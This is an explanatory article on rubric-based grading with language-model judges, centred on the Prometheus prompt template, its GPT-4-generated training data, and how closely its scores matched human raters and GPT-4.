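# Prometheus-style rubric prompting: scored feedback from language models, and when a scoring rubric in the prompt improves evaluation

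## How a language model scores text against a rubric

Rubric prompting is a method of grading text with a language model. A person writes a score rubric, which consists of a criterion and level descriptions that explain what a response must be like to earn each score. The person then puts the rubric and the response into the prompt of a language model, called the judge. The judge writes a short critique, called the feedback, and gives a score, usually from 1 to 5.

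Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement, where they turn an unspoken sense of quality into standards that another grader can apply. The terms "holistic" and "analytic" also come from that field. Graders give one overall score with a holistic rubric and a separate score for each criterion with an analytic one. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *PROMETHEUS*, trained an open model to grade against rubrics, and their prompt format became a common template.

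### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program cannot easily mark a travel blog post about Hawaii, because two good posts may share hardly any wording. The older automatic measures depend on shared wording. BLEU, from machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference text. ROUGE, used for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. A good answer in different words scores badly on both. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports an average rank correlation of 0.165 between a common version of ROUGE and human ratings of news summaries, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation.

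People can rate such answers, but they are slower and more expensive than a language model. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that human ratings cost $1.30 and took 258 seconds per query. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, cost about six cents and took about two seconds.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on chatbot answers to 80 open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same answer as a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters picked the same answer 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. Results like these made language models a standard substitute for human raters within a year or so, and the models of 2026 are far stronger than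 GPT-4 was.

### Direct assessment and pairwise ranking

A judge can either score one response by itself (direct assessment) or choose the better of two responses to the same question (pairwise ranking).

Pairwise ranking is the easier task, since the judge has something to compare with, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten systems make 45 pairs for every question, and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the two responses can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict was consistent in only 65.0% of cases. For Anthropic's Claude-v1, the figure was 23.8%. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the same response wins both times, which doubles the number of judgments.

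Direct assessment avoids the ordering problem and needs one call per response. It also shows whether a response is good enough, which a ranking cannot do if both candidates are bad. But whole-number scores often fail to separate two responses of similar quality, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than rankings do when the judge model changes. In their data, GPT-4's direct scores, converted into preferences, matched people's preferences 85% of the time, as its rankings did, but produced more ties, leaving 739 decided votes compared with 859 for rankings.

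A bare criterion fits either format. Level descriptions belong to direct assessment, because they define what a particular number means.

### The parts of a scoring prompt

Suppose the task is to grade explanations of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old. A full scoring prompt might contain the following parts, though most real prompts leave some out.

| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
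| Task description | Read the question and the response, then grade the response | Sets the job and the output format |
| Criterion | Would a ten-year-old understand the explanation? | Limits the grade to one quality |
| Level descriptions | 1: full of unexplained technical terms; 3: mostly plain, with a few hard terms; 5: everyday words throughout | Fix the meaning of each score |
| Reference answer | An explanation that would earn a 5 | Gives the judge something to compare with |
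| Scored examples | A different explanation, with the 2 it received | Show how strictly to grade |
| Request for feedback | Write a critique first, then the score | Makes the score follow from stated reasons |

Rubrics describe each level because a bare scale from 1 to 5 leaves the meaning of a 3 up to the judge. Liu and colleagues noticed that models using such a scale tend to give most responses the same score, often 3.

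Kim and colleagues include a reference answer so that the judge need not solve the task itself. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 would accept wrong solutions to maths problems it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the wrong working misled it. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, it accepted wrong answers 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 6 times when told to solve the problem first. This fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and was then shown that solution as the reference answer, so no person had to write one. The effect is large, though the sample is tiny.

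The evidence on examples is more mixed. In the same study, adding three sample verdicts raised GPT-4's consistency when the answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%, at four times the cost, but the researchers warned that a consistent judge may not be accurate. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) added five graded examples to a prompt for marking college chemistry answers, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 decisions, 54 improved and 32 got worse.

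The prompt asks for feedback before the score because language models write from left to right, so a critique can influence the score only if it comes first. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that ChatGPT's ratings were consistently closer to human ratings when it was asked to explain them. But Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found no systematic gain from step-by-step reasoning or from examples. Feedback still gives a reader something to check, although it may not be the real cause of the score.

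### Prompts before Prometheus

The simplest early prompts named no criteria. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 system for simulating human feedback, had the judge choose the better of two responses according to its own preference. The "vanilla" judge in *JudgeBench* (2024) uses an adaptation of that prompt and returns only its choice. Zheng and colleagues' prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and required a short explanation before the verdict, but it left the judge to weigh those qualities against one another. Kim and colleagues objected that preferences depend on the use. For example, someone who wants playful answers and someone who wants culturally careful ones need different grades for the same text.

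G-Eval, the method of Liu and colleagues, grades one quality at a time. For coherence in a summary, the prompt describes the task and defines coherence. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a clear order. These steps then go into the prompt with the article and the summary, and the model gives a score but no feedback. To avoid too many identical scores, G-Eval multiplies each possible score by the probability the model gives it and adds up the results, so a model that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 yields 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so the researchers sampled 20 answers and used the frequency of each score instead.

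With GPT-4, G-Eval reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of the summaries. The correlation was 0.500 without the evaluation steps, and 0.479 with a plain request for a score from 1 to 5 that included neither steps nor definition. Most of the improvement over ROUGE therefore came from the model, with a small gain from the more detailed prompt.

FLASK, from Ye and colleagues, comes closest to the later Prometheus format. It divides quality into 12 skills, including logical correctness, factuality, completeness, readability and harmlessness, and each skill has a handwritten rubric that describes five score levels. For logical correctness, a 4 means minor errors that are easy to fix and a 5 means a completely accurate answer. GPT-4 first selects the three skills that matter most for each instruction. The judge then receives the instruction, a reference answer, the response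 and the three rubrics, and writes feedback on each skill before scoring it. For the 89 hardest questions, FLASK uses instance-specific rubrics, which consist of up to five sub-questions specific to one question.

The team also removed parts of the prompt one at a time and compared GPT-4's scores with those of human raters on four chatbots' answers to 200 instructions.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Pearson correlation with human scores |
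|---|---|
| Full FLASK prompt | 0.732 |
| Without score rubrics | 0.696 |
| Without feedback before the score | 0.683 |
| Without reference answer | 0.566 |
| One overall score, with reference answer | 0.673 |

The reference answer mattered far more than the rubrics, perhaps partly because many of the questions come from older tests of maths, coding and factual knowledge, where a reference supplies the right answer. The last row also makes FLASK look somewhat better than it is. To compare an overall score with human scores for separate skills, the researchers had to assign that one number to every skill, so it could not reflect differences between them. The benefit of skill rubrics also depended on the judge. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they left the Pearson correlation almost unchanged (0.449 against 0.450) but improved the rank correlation.

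### How to measure agreement

Human agreement is how closely a judge's scores match people's scores on the same responses. There are several ways to measure it, and they can give very different results.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The calculation uses each score's distance above or below that rater's own average to measure whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The result runs from −1 to 1.

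Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores. A pair of responses is concordant if judge and human rank it the same way, and discordant if they rank it in opposite ways. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus discordant ones, divided by the total number of pairs, usually with a correction for ties. Spearman's correlation, the rank correlation in the G-Eval results, is Pearson's calculated on ranks. Ties can make tau misleading. When Liu and colleagues replaced whole-number scores with finer weighted ones, Spearman's correlation rose from 0.502 to 0.514 but tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418, because pairs tied under the whole-number scores had not counted as errors.

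Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same scores fell on the responses at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha works for any number of raters, so researchers often use it for groups of people.

Macro F1 treats each score as a separate category. For a score of 4, precision is the share of texts the judge scored 4 that people also scored 4, and recall is the share of texts people scored 4 that the judge also scored 4. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all the scores, so a rare score counts as much as a common one.

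Now take five responses and a judge that scores every one of them a point too low.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The human average is 3.4 and the judge's is 2.4. Subtracting each row's average from its scores gives −1.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6, 1.6 in both rows, so the Pearson correlation is exactly 1. Kendall's tau, corrected for the tie between B and C, is also 1. No score matches, so macro F1 is 0. Alpha is 0.65 when disagreement is measured by squared differences, since the observed disagreement is 1 and the expected disagreement is about 2.87.

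The judge ranks the five responses in the same order as people do, so the error doesn't matter for ranking. It does matter if a response needs a 4 to pass, because people would pass D and E, while the judge would pass only E.

Real judges show a milder form of the same gap. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations on four qualities, such as helpfulness. The conversations and reference scores were synthetic. Depending on the quality, the model matched the reference score exactly in only 38 to 58% of cases but came within one step in 85 to 93%. Spearman correlations were between 0.698 and 0.786. The model tended to give scores at the ends of the scale, so its errors were not a constant shift.

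### Agreement among the human raters

A judge's correlation with human scores means little unless you know how closely the human raters agreed with one another. A correlation of 0.6 is poor if the raters nearly always give the same score, but it may be about as good as any judge could do if they disagree widely, because much of the variation in their scores is then noise.

FLASK shows how much agreement varies by skill. Three people scored each response. On logical correctness, their alpha was 0.730 and GPT-4's Pearson correlation with them was 0.896. On readability, the figures were 0.089 and 0.223. Alpha and Pearson correlation are on different scales, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but they rise and fall together across most skills. GPT-4's low correlation on readability may be due more to the lack of a shared human standard than to a fault in the judge. Liu and colleagues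 cite an even lower alpha, 0.07, among annotators comparing human-written and GPT-3.5 summaries.

Bavaresco and colleagues compare a model's agreement with human raters to a benchmark, which is an estimate of how well a single rater's scores match the pooled scores of all raters. On one dialogue dataset the benchmark was 0.61 and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, reached only 0.22. On a recipe dataset the benchmark was 0.65 and GPT-4o reached 0.78. A model can exceed the benchmark, which the researchers call an upper bound, because it may track the group's opinion better than one member does. The researchers also caution that people and models may agree because they share a bias, in which case the human scores need checking too.

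Inter-judge agreement, how closely several model judges match one another, cannot replace comparing their scores with people's. Ye and colleagues found an alpha of 0.471 between GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4, close to the 0.488 between their human raters. But the models agreed least on logical robustness, where people agreed fairly well, and had an alpha of 0.470 on readability, where people hardly agreed.

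## Prometheus: the prompt, the training data and the model

In 2023, anyone who wanted to grade text against their own rubric had few alternatives to GPT-4. Kim and colleagues objected that OpenAI does not disclose how GPT-4 works, charges for every call, and can change the model at any time, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. They estimated that grading four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. An open model avoids these problems because anyone can download it and keep the same version. But in the team's early trials, even an open model with 70 billion parameters could not grade well against a custom rubric.

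The Prometheus paper, published in October 2023, introduced a prompt that gives the judge both a rubric and a reference answer. The team then trained Prometheus, an open model much smaller than GPT-4, on 100,000 grading examples that GPT-4 had written in this format.

### The template

The prompt is a form with fixed headings and blanks. The user fills in the blanks in this order:

| Field | Contents |
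|---|---|
| Task description | Fixed text that lists the materials below and gives the judge its rules |
| Instruction | The request that the response answers, with any text the request refers to |
| Response | The text to grade |
| Reference answer | A response to the same instruction that would earn a 5 |
| Criterion | One question about quality, in square brackets |
| Scores 1 to 5 | Five level descriptions, one per line |
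| Feedback | A heading with nothing after it, where the judge starts to write |

The task description contains four rules. The judge must write detailed feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". It must then give a whole number from 1 to 5, keep to a set output format, and add no greeting, conclusion or further explanation.

The model writes its feedback, then the marker [RESULT], then the score. A program finds the marker and reads the number after it. Kim and colleagues also found that a phrase like this between the feedback and the score was important to keep the output from degenerating, which usually means breaking down into repetition or nonsense.

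Each prompt covers one criterion, so a user who cares about four qualities has to run it four times. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of how well judges grade the tool use of AI agents, had to call Prometheus 2, the model's successor, four times for every item, changing only the rubric. Its other judges scored all four qualities in one call.

KAIST AI, the South Korean university department that released Prometheus, also requires users to put the completed form in the conversation format of Llama 2, the model Prometheus is built on. The conversation must open with a message telling the model that it is a fair evaluator. Without this format and message, the model may behave unexpectedly, since all its training examples had them.

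The reference answer saves the judge from solving the task itself. According to Kim and colleagues, the rubric similarly saves it from working out which qualities matter for each instruction.

The reference answer can also influence what the judge looks for. In one of the team's examples, the instruction asks why someone might prefer a small local shop to a large chain store, and the criterion is whether the response gives a balanced view. The response lists six advantages of local shops. GPT-4 and Prometheus both gave it a 4 and pointed out that the reference answer also mentions the attractions of chain stores, which the instruction had not asked for. Human annotators considered Prometheus's feedback on this response too critical.

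### A worked example

Kim and colleagues mention "Is it formal enough to send to my boss" as a possible criterion. The rest of the following example is invented.

| Field | Invented contents |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Write an email to my manager, Dana, asking to move Thursday's budget review to Tuesday because the supplier's figures are late. |
| Response | Hey Dana! The supplier still hasn't sent us their numbers (shocker!), so Thursday's budget review is a no-go. Could we move it to Tuesday at 10:00? I will send you the updated budget on Monday so that you have time to read it. Thanks a million, Sam |
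| Reference answer | Dear Dana, The supplier has not yet sent its figures, so the budget will not be complete by Thursday. Could we move the review to Tuesday at 10:00? I will send you the updated budget on Monday so that you have time to read it. Kind regards, Sam |
| Criterion | Is it formal enough to send to my boss? |
| Score 1 | Slang, jokes or rudeness throughout. The user could not send any of it. |
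| Score 2 | Mostly casual. The user would have to rewrite most sentences. |
| Score 3 | The main request is polite, but three or more casual phrases need replacing. |
| Score 4 | Formal, apart from one or two casual phrases. |
| Score 5 | Formal and polite from greeting to sign-off. The user could send it unchanged. |

A good judge might produce this output:

> The request to move the meeting is polite, and the sentence about the updated budget would suit a work email. However, "Hey Dana!", "shocker", "a no-go" and "Thanks a million" are too casual for a manager. The reference answer explains the delay in neutral words. The user would have to replace four phrases but could keep the request as it stands. So the overall score is 3. [RESULT] 3

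The email contains everything Dana needs to know, so a judge that graded it for helpfulness might give it a 5. But the rubric limits the grade to formality, so an email as formal as the reference answer should get a 5 even if it suggested Wednesday, which is the wrong day.

The invented descriptions are unusually easy to apply because a judge can count casual phrases, but many of the real ones are vaguer. KAIST AI's sample prompt contains a rubric on whether a model recognises the user's emotions and responds appropriately. At level 3 the model "typically" does so but occasionally misjudges the user's feelings, and at level 4 it "often" does so with minor misjudgments. "Typically" and "often" suggest about the same frequency, so a judge may have to rely on the level numbers to tell which is higher. Both descriptions also refer to how regularly a model succeeds over many conversations, but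 the judge sees only one response.

### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

Kim and colleagues built a dataset called the Feedback Collection to train a judge on this template. It contains many completed examples with feedback and scores, nearly all written by GPT-4.

| Step | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed rubrics | The researchers' own ideas | Rubrics written by hand | 50 |
| New rubrics | Four seed rubrics chosen at random | A new rubric, then a paraphrase of it | 1,000 |
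| Instructions | One rubric | An instruction and a reference answer, 20 times per rubric | 20,000 |
| Responses | Rubric, instruction, reference answer and a target score | A response and feedback, once for each score from 1 to 5 | 100,000 |

The four seed rubrics served as in-context demonstrations of format and level of detail. The team prompted GPT-4 to write a new criterion that people in different settings or industries might find useful. GPT-4 then reworded the criterion so that Prometheus would learn to handle similar rubrics phrased differently. The team repeated this cycle for ten rounds.

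The team checked that the rubrics were varied by using ROUGE to compare the wording of random pairs of criteria, and found little overlap. But two criteria can describe the same quality in different words, and the paraphrasing step was designed to produce such pairs, so the dataset may cover well under 1,000 distinct qualities.

The instructions had to fit the rubrics, since a rubric about formality makes little sense for a maths problem. GPT-4 therefore wrote 20 instructions for each rubric. Its prompt required problems that depend on the quality in the rubric but do not mention it. Under the boss criterion, for example, a suitable instruction would request an email to a manager without saying that the email should be formal. If the instruction mentioned formality, even a weak model could aim for it.

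GPT-4 wrote the reference answer in the same call as the instruction. The prompt required a detailed answer, unless the rubric was about brevity, written as a well-prompted GPT-4 normally would. So a score of 5 in the Feedback Collection reflects GPT-4's judgment of an excellent answer and GPT-4's style. No person wrote or approved a reference answer for each instruction.

### Scores that came before the responses

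In the last step, GPT-4 received a target score and wrote a response to match it. With a target of 2 and the invented rubric above, it would have to write a mostly casual email and then explain why that email deserves a 2. The prompt prohibited using the rubric's keywords in the response or copying the level descriptions into the feedback. Each piece of feedback had to end by stating the overall score in words, which is why the worked example does too. A model trained on such text therefore writes its score before it reaches the marker.

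GPT-4 normally writes good answers, but a judge model also has to be trained on bad and mediocre ones. So Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 deliberately write responses for the lower scores, which they believed no one had done before. They first tried generating all the parts at once, but the responses and feedback came out much alike whatever the score. Using one call for the instruction and reference answer and another for the response and feedback gave better results and cost less.

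But it also means that each score in the dataset is the one GPT-4 was told to aim for, not a grade given after reading the response. If GPT-4 was asked for a response that deserved a 2 and wrote something better, the label was still 2. Such mismatches seem to have been fairly common, because when GPT-4 later graded test responses made in the same way, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.74 with the original targets.

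The feedback has a related weakness, because GPT-4 was given the score before it wrote the critique, while Prometheus is trained to write the critique first and then a score that follows from it. The training examples therefore show how to justify a given score, which may differ from how to arrive at one. Deliberately bad responses may also have more obvious flaws than a weak model's ordinary answers.

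### Balanced lengths and scores

Language models tend to give longer responses higher scores, and a model can learn this habit from a training set whose best responses are also its longest. The prompt for each response therefore asked for the same number of sentences as the reference answer. Most responses were around 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long regardless of their score, so length does little to help a model trained on them predict the score.

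Requiring equal length doesn't suit every criterion. A response that deserves a 1 for brevity would normally be much longer than one that deserves a 5, but here both had to have the same number of sentences. GPT-4 could make the low-scoring response wordy only by writing longer sentences or filling them with irrelevant material.

The team also balanced the scores, with exactly 20,000 responses for each. If most responses had a score of 5, the model could do well in training by giving everything a 5. Ordinary data has this problem. To train a comparison model, the team started with about 67,500 chatbot responses from the FLASK dataset, but so many had a score of 5 that only 30,000 responses remained after balancing.

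The researchers also checked that the level descriptions become steadily more positive from 1 to 5. If the descriptions for 1 to 4 all sounded equally harsh, a judge might learn to treat any small fault as a serious one.

The feedback was the least varied part of the dataset. The team found that 26% of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 43% for instructions and 60% for rubrics. Some repetition is natural in critiques that all serve the same purpose, and the compulsory last sentence adds to it.

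### Training the model

Prometheus started from Llama-2-Chat, a family of open models from Meta. Meta trained the models on 2 trillion tokens of public text, then adapted them for conversation using example dialogues and human preferences (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Kim and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions on the Feedback Collection.

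During fine-tuning, the model sees a completed form and has to predict the feedback, the marker and the score one token at a time. A quantity called the loss measures how badly it does, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. For an output of T tokens, the standard loss is:

loss = −(1 ÷ T) × the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) for t = 1 to T

Here x is the whole prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in GPT-4's output, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the output. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to every token in GPT-4's output, the loss is 0.

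The sum includes only the feedback, the marker and the score. The model reads the instruction, response, reference answer and rubric, but is not trained to predict them. When the team included the prompt in the loss, the resulting judge performed poorly. A likely reason is that the prompt is much longer than the output, so most of the training would have gone into predicting rubrics and reference answers, which the user always supplies.

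In an output of 150 tokens, the score is the final digit and accounts for less than 1% of the terms in the loss, so nearly all the training goes into learning to write feedback. The loss also ignores the order of the scores. If the right score is 4 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss on that token is the same whether the remaining 0.4 is on 5 or on 1, although a 1 would be a far worse mistake.

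The team used eight Nvidia A100 processors, modest hardware by the standards of the field, and mostly kept the default settings of Meta's published fine-tuning code. The choice of base model made little difference in their tests, though a version of Llama for programming wrote more detailed feedback on code.

Fine-tuning made the judge's output easier for a program to read. The original Llama-2-Chat often didn't follow the required format and wrote, for example, "Score: 4 out of 5" instead of the marker and number. The team wrote rules to recognise such variants, but some outputs still had no readable score. Prometheus followed the format without these rules, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no special training for it.

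The researchers ran all their judges at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. A temperature of 0 would have made the scores repeatable, but the researchers found that the judges then failed to write meaningful feedback. At 1.0, Prometheus can score the same response 3 on one run and 4 on the next. Keeping a fixed copy of an open model therefore rules out changes by a vendor but does not guarantee identical scores.

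KAIST AI released the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and users can grade responses with it without calling GPT-4 each time. But because GPT-4 had written the training data, KAIST AI also stated in the release that the dataset and the model were subject to OpenAI's terms of use.

### Why the prompt had no scored examples

In-context material is anything in the prompt that guides the model without changing its parameters. In Prometheus, it consists of the rubric and the reference answer. The template has no place for scored examples, although the reference answer comes close because it is labelled as a 5. For the other four scores, the prompt provides only the rubric's descriptions.

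The main obstacle to adding a second completed form was the model's length limit. A Llama 2 model can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, including both the prompt and the output. Many completed forms were long, up to about 3,072 tokens in most cases, which left roughly 1,000 tokens. The feedback and score could use up to 256 of those, so a second form of similar length, with its own instruction, reference answer and rubric, would not have fitted.

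Kim and colleagues mentioned this limit when discussing the original Llama-2-Chat, because a few demonstrations might have taught it the output format without fine-tuning. They also wanted to try adding a reference answer for a score of 1 or some background knowledge about the topic, but left both to later work for lack of space. A short scored example might still have fit, since a second response to the same instruction would take about 200 tokens and could share the rubric and reference answer already in the prompt. The team did not report trying this.

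Users of large commercial models no longer face this limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation for a model released in September 2026, gives a limit of a million tokens, enough for more than 300 forms of 3,072 tokens. At the listed price of $10 per million input tokens, five such forms would add about 15 cents to each judgment. The choice to include scored examples now depends on whether they improve the scores enough to justify that cost.

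### Later uses of the template and data

Researchers have kept using the prompt and the training data long after stronger models replaced Llama 2. *prometheus 7b v2.0*, a version of Prometheus 2, was trained on the same 100,000 items plus 200,000 more for pairwise ranking, according to its model card.

Other researchers have given the prompt to models not specially trained as judges, usually with changes. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) kept most of the wording but removed the reference answer, changed the scale to 0 to 4, and replaced the marker with a separate line for the rating. Two small general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B, then each graded 1,000 responses 30 times. This is still Prometheus-style rubric prompting, but results from the modified prompt do not apply directly to the full template, because the judge has no reference answer to compare the response with.

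Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, used the Feedback Collection to train a diffusion language model as a judge. Such models can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. The researchers blanked out parts of the prompt template, showed the model a few scored examples, and let it fill in the blanks. In one case it replaced the level descriptions with bare numbers, such as "Score of 1.2" for level 2 and "Score of 4.8" for level 4.

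With the best training method for one of Fujinuma and Sakaguchi's two models, the completed prompts raised the rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries from 0.507 to 0.535. With another training method, the prompts lowered it slightly, from 0.481 to 0.465. The researchers attribute much of the benefit to the decimals, which made the judge more likely to give scores between whole numbers. The original template allows only integers.

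## Prometheus: how far its scores matched people's and GPT-4's

Kim and colleagues' main result is that the 13-billion-parameter version of Prometheus agreed with human raters about as closely as GPT-4 did in a study of 45 items. Prometheus also agreed closely with GPT-4 on a test set made the same way as its training data, but the correlation fell by almost half on three other test sets.

### The human study

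The team picked the 45 items at random from three test sets, leaving out maths and coding, and each item had its own rubric. GPT-4 wrote Feedback Bench, the team's own set, by the same procedure as the Feedback Collection. Vicuna Bench has 80 questions for chatbots, and MT Bench has the 80 that Zheng and colleagues used. For both of these, the team wrote a rubric for each question by hand and had GPT-4 write the reference answers.

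Nine crowdworkers each rated 45 items, which took at least three hours and paid $50. They read the same material as the judge models, including the rubric and reference answer, and scored the response. They then read feedback from two judges, in random order, and either chose the better feedback or answered that the two were equally good or both bad. Three workers compared Prometheus with GPT-4, three compared Prometheus with GPT-3.5, and three compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

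Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, according to Kim and colleagues) and 0.392 for GPT-3.5.

The workers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time, and to GPT-3.5's 79.57% of the time. Three workers judging 45 items each would cast 135 votes, but no whole number of votes out of 135 gives 58.62%, so the percentage probably excludes ties and cases where both pieces of feedback were bad. The largest total that fits is 116 votes, with 68 for Prometheus. Even with that many votes, a 95% interval runs from just under 50% to about 68%, so the preference over GPT-4 could be due to chance. The preference over GPT-3.5 fits 74 votes out of 93, which is far too lopsided to be due to chance.

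The workers rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly because it was too general or abstract, and Prometheus's mainly because it was too critical. Kim and colleagues suspect that training a model only to grade makes its feedback focus on faults. They point out that this could help developers find a model's weaknesses, but could also make the judge unfairly harsh.

The workers' preferences are weak evidence that the feedback was accurate. In one example, the question is which way a man is facing if he stands facing a pole shortly after sunrise and its shadow falls exactly to his right. Morning shadows point west, so he is facing south, but the response's answer was east. GPT-4's feedback gave the right answer and a score of 3. Prometheus scored the response 1 and gave the answer as west, which is also wrong. The workers still rejected GPT-4's feedback as too abstract. A 1 may well be the fairer score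 for a wrong answer, but anyone who used Prometheus's feedback to correct the response would still have had a wrong answer.

### How much 45 items can show

A correlation from 45 items is uncertain, and a standard calculation shows by how much. Correlations near 1 have a lopsided sampling distribution, so the calculation first converts the correlation r to a quantity called Fisher's z, which is roughly normal:

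z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For r = 0.897, z is ½ × ln(1.897 ÷ 0.103) = 1.457. The standard error of z depends only on the number of items n:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(n − 3) = 1 ÷ √42 = 0.154

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 1.457 − 0.302 = 1.155 to 1.457 + 0.302 = 1.759. These limits convert back to correlations of 0.82 and 0.94, using r = (e²ᶻ − 1) ÷ (e²ᶻ + 1). The same steps give the other two intervals.

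| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.897 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| GPT-4 | 0.882 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.392 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

The study therefore shows that Prometheus and GPT-4 both did better than GPT-3.5 on these items, but not which of the two was better. Because both judges scored the same items, a paired comparison can detect smaller differences than a check for overlapping intervals. But even if the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, a standard paired test (Williams's test) would give a t value of about 0.9, below the usual threshold of about 2. Kim and colleagues claim only that the two are on a par, and mention human error as one possible reason for Prometheus's slightly higher figure.

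The Prometheus paper also acknowledges that leaving out maths and coding helped, since GPT-4 was hardest to match in those areas. In one of its examples, a model had written a C++ program that should count how often a particular word occurs in a file. The program overwrites the search word with each word it reads, then compares that word with itself, so it counts every word in the file. GPT-4 found the bug, but Prometheus called the program correct and efficient and gave it a 5.

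Two other features of the study probably raised the correlations for all the judges. Some items came from Feedback Bench, where GPT-4 had written responses to fit each score from 1 to 5. Raters agree more easily on the order of responses when some are terrible and others excellent than when all are fairly good. The workers and the judges also compared each response with the same reference answer, labelled as a 5. People who saw only the question and the response might have given different scores.

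It's also unclear how independent the human scores were. Workers had instructions to score the response before answering questions about the feedback, but both tasks were on the same page, and the feedback ended with the judge's own score. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* warns that people who see a machine's assessment before forming their own opinion tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong, so workers who looked ahead could have been influenced. The influence can't have been overwhelming, though, because the workers also saw GPT-3.5's scores and mostly disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues do not report how closely the workers agreed with one another, so the 0.897 can't be compared with agreement between people.

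### Agreement with GPT-4

The comparison with GPT-4 was much larger, with 2,360 items and 1,222 rubrics. Feedback Bench supplied 2,000 items. Half of these used the 1,000 rubrics from the training data with new instructions, and the other half used 50 new rubrics. The rest came from Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and 200 FLASK instructions, which use 12 skill rubrics.

The table gives Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores. On Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, GPT-4 read each response and scored it. On Feedback Bench, the "GPT-4 score" was the score GPT-4 was told to aim for when it wrote the response.

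| Judge | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.558 | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4, scoring again | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

On Feedback Bench, Prometheus recovered GPT-4's target scores better than GPT-4 did. This doesn't make it the better judge, because it was trained on 100,000 GPT-4 responses and could learn what GPT-4 typically writes when asked for a 2 or a 4. Kim and colleagues consider the result natural for a model trained on such similar data. New rubrics made almost no difference (0.861 with the training rubrics and 0.860 with the new ones), but GPT-4 also wrote the new items, which had the same kind of instruction.

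On the other three sets, the responses came from ordinary chatbots, and Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4 was about 0.47. GPT-4's agreement with its own earlier scores was between 0.835 and 0.952, so randomness in its scoring explains little of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that the instructions in these sets were too different from the training data. The Feedback Collection's instructions are long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for new ways to reduce traffic and pollution, while the benchmarks contain short ones, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics.

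The original Llama-2-Chat 13B received the same rubrics and reference answers as Prometheus, but its scores were almost unrelated to GPT-4's, with a slightly negative correlation on MT Bench. The 70B version did better but still trailed Prometheus, which is less than a fifth of its size. For the open models of 2023, a good prompt wasn't enough to match GPT-4's scoring, and most of Prometheus's ability came from fine-tuning.

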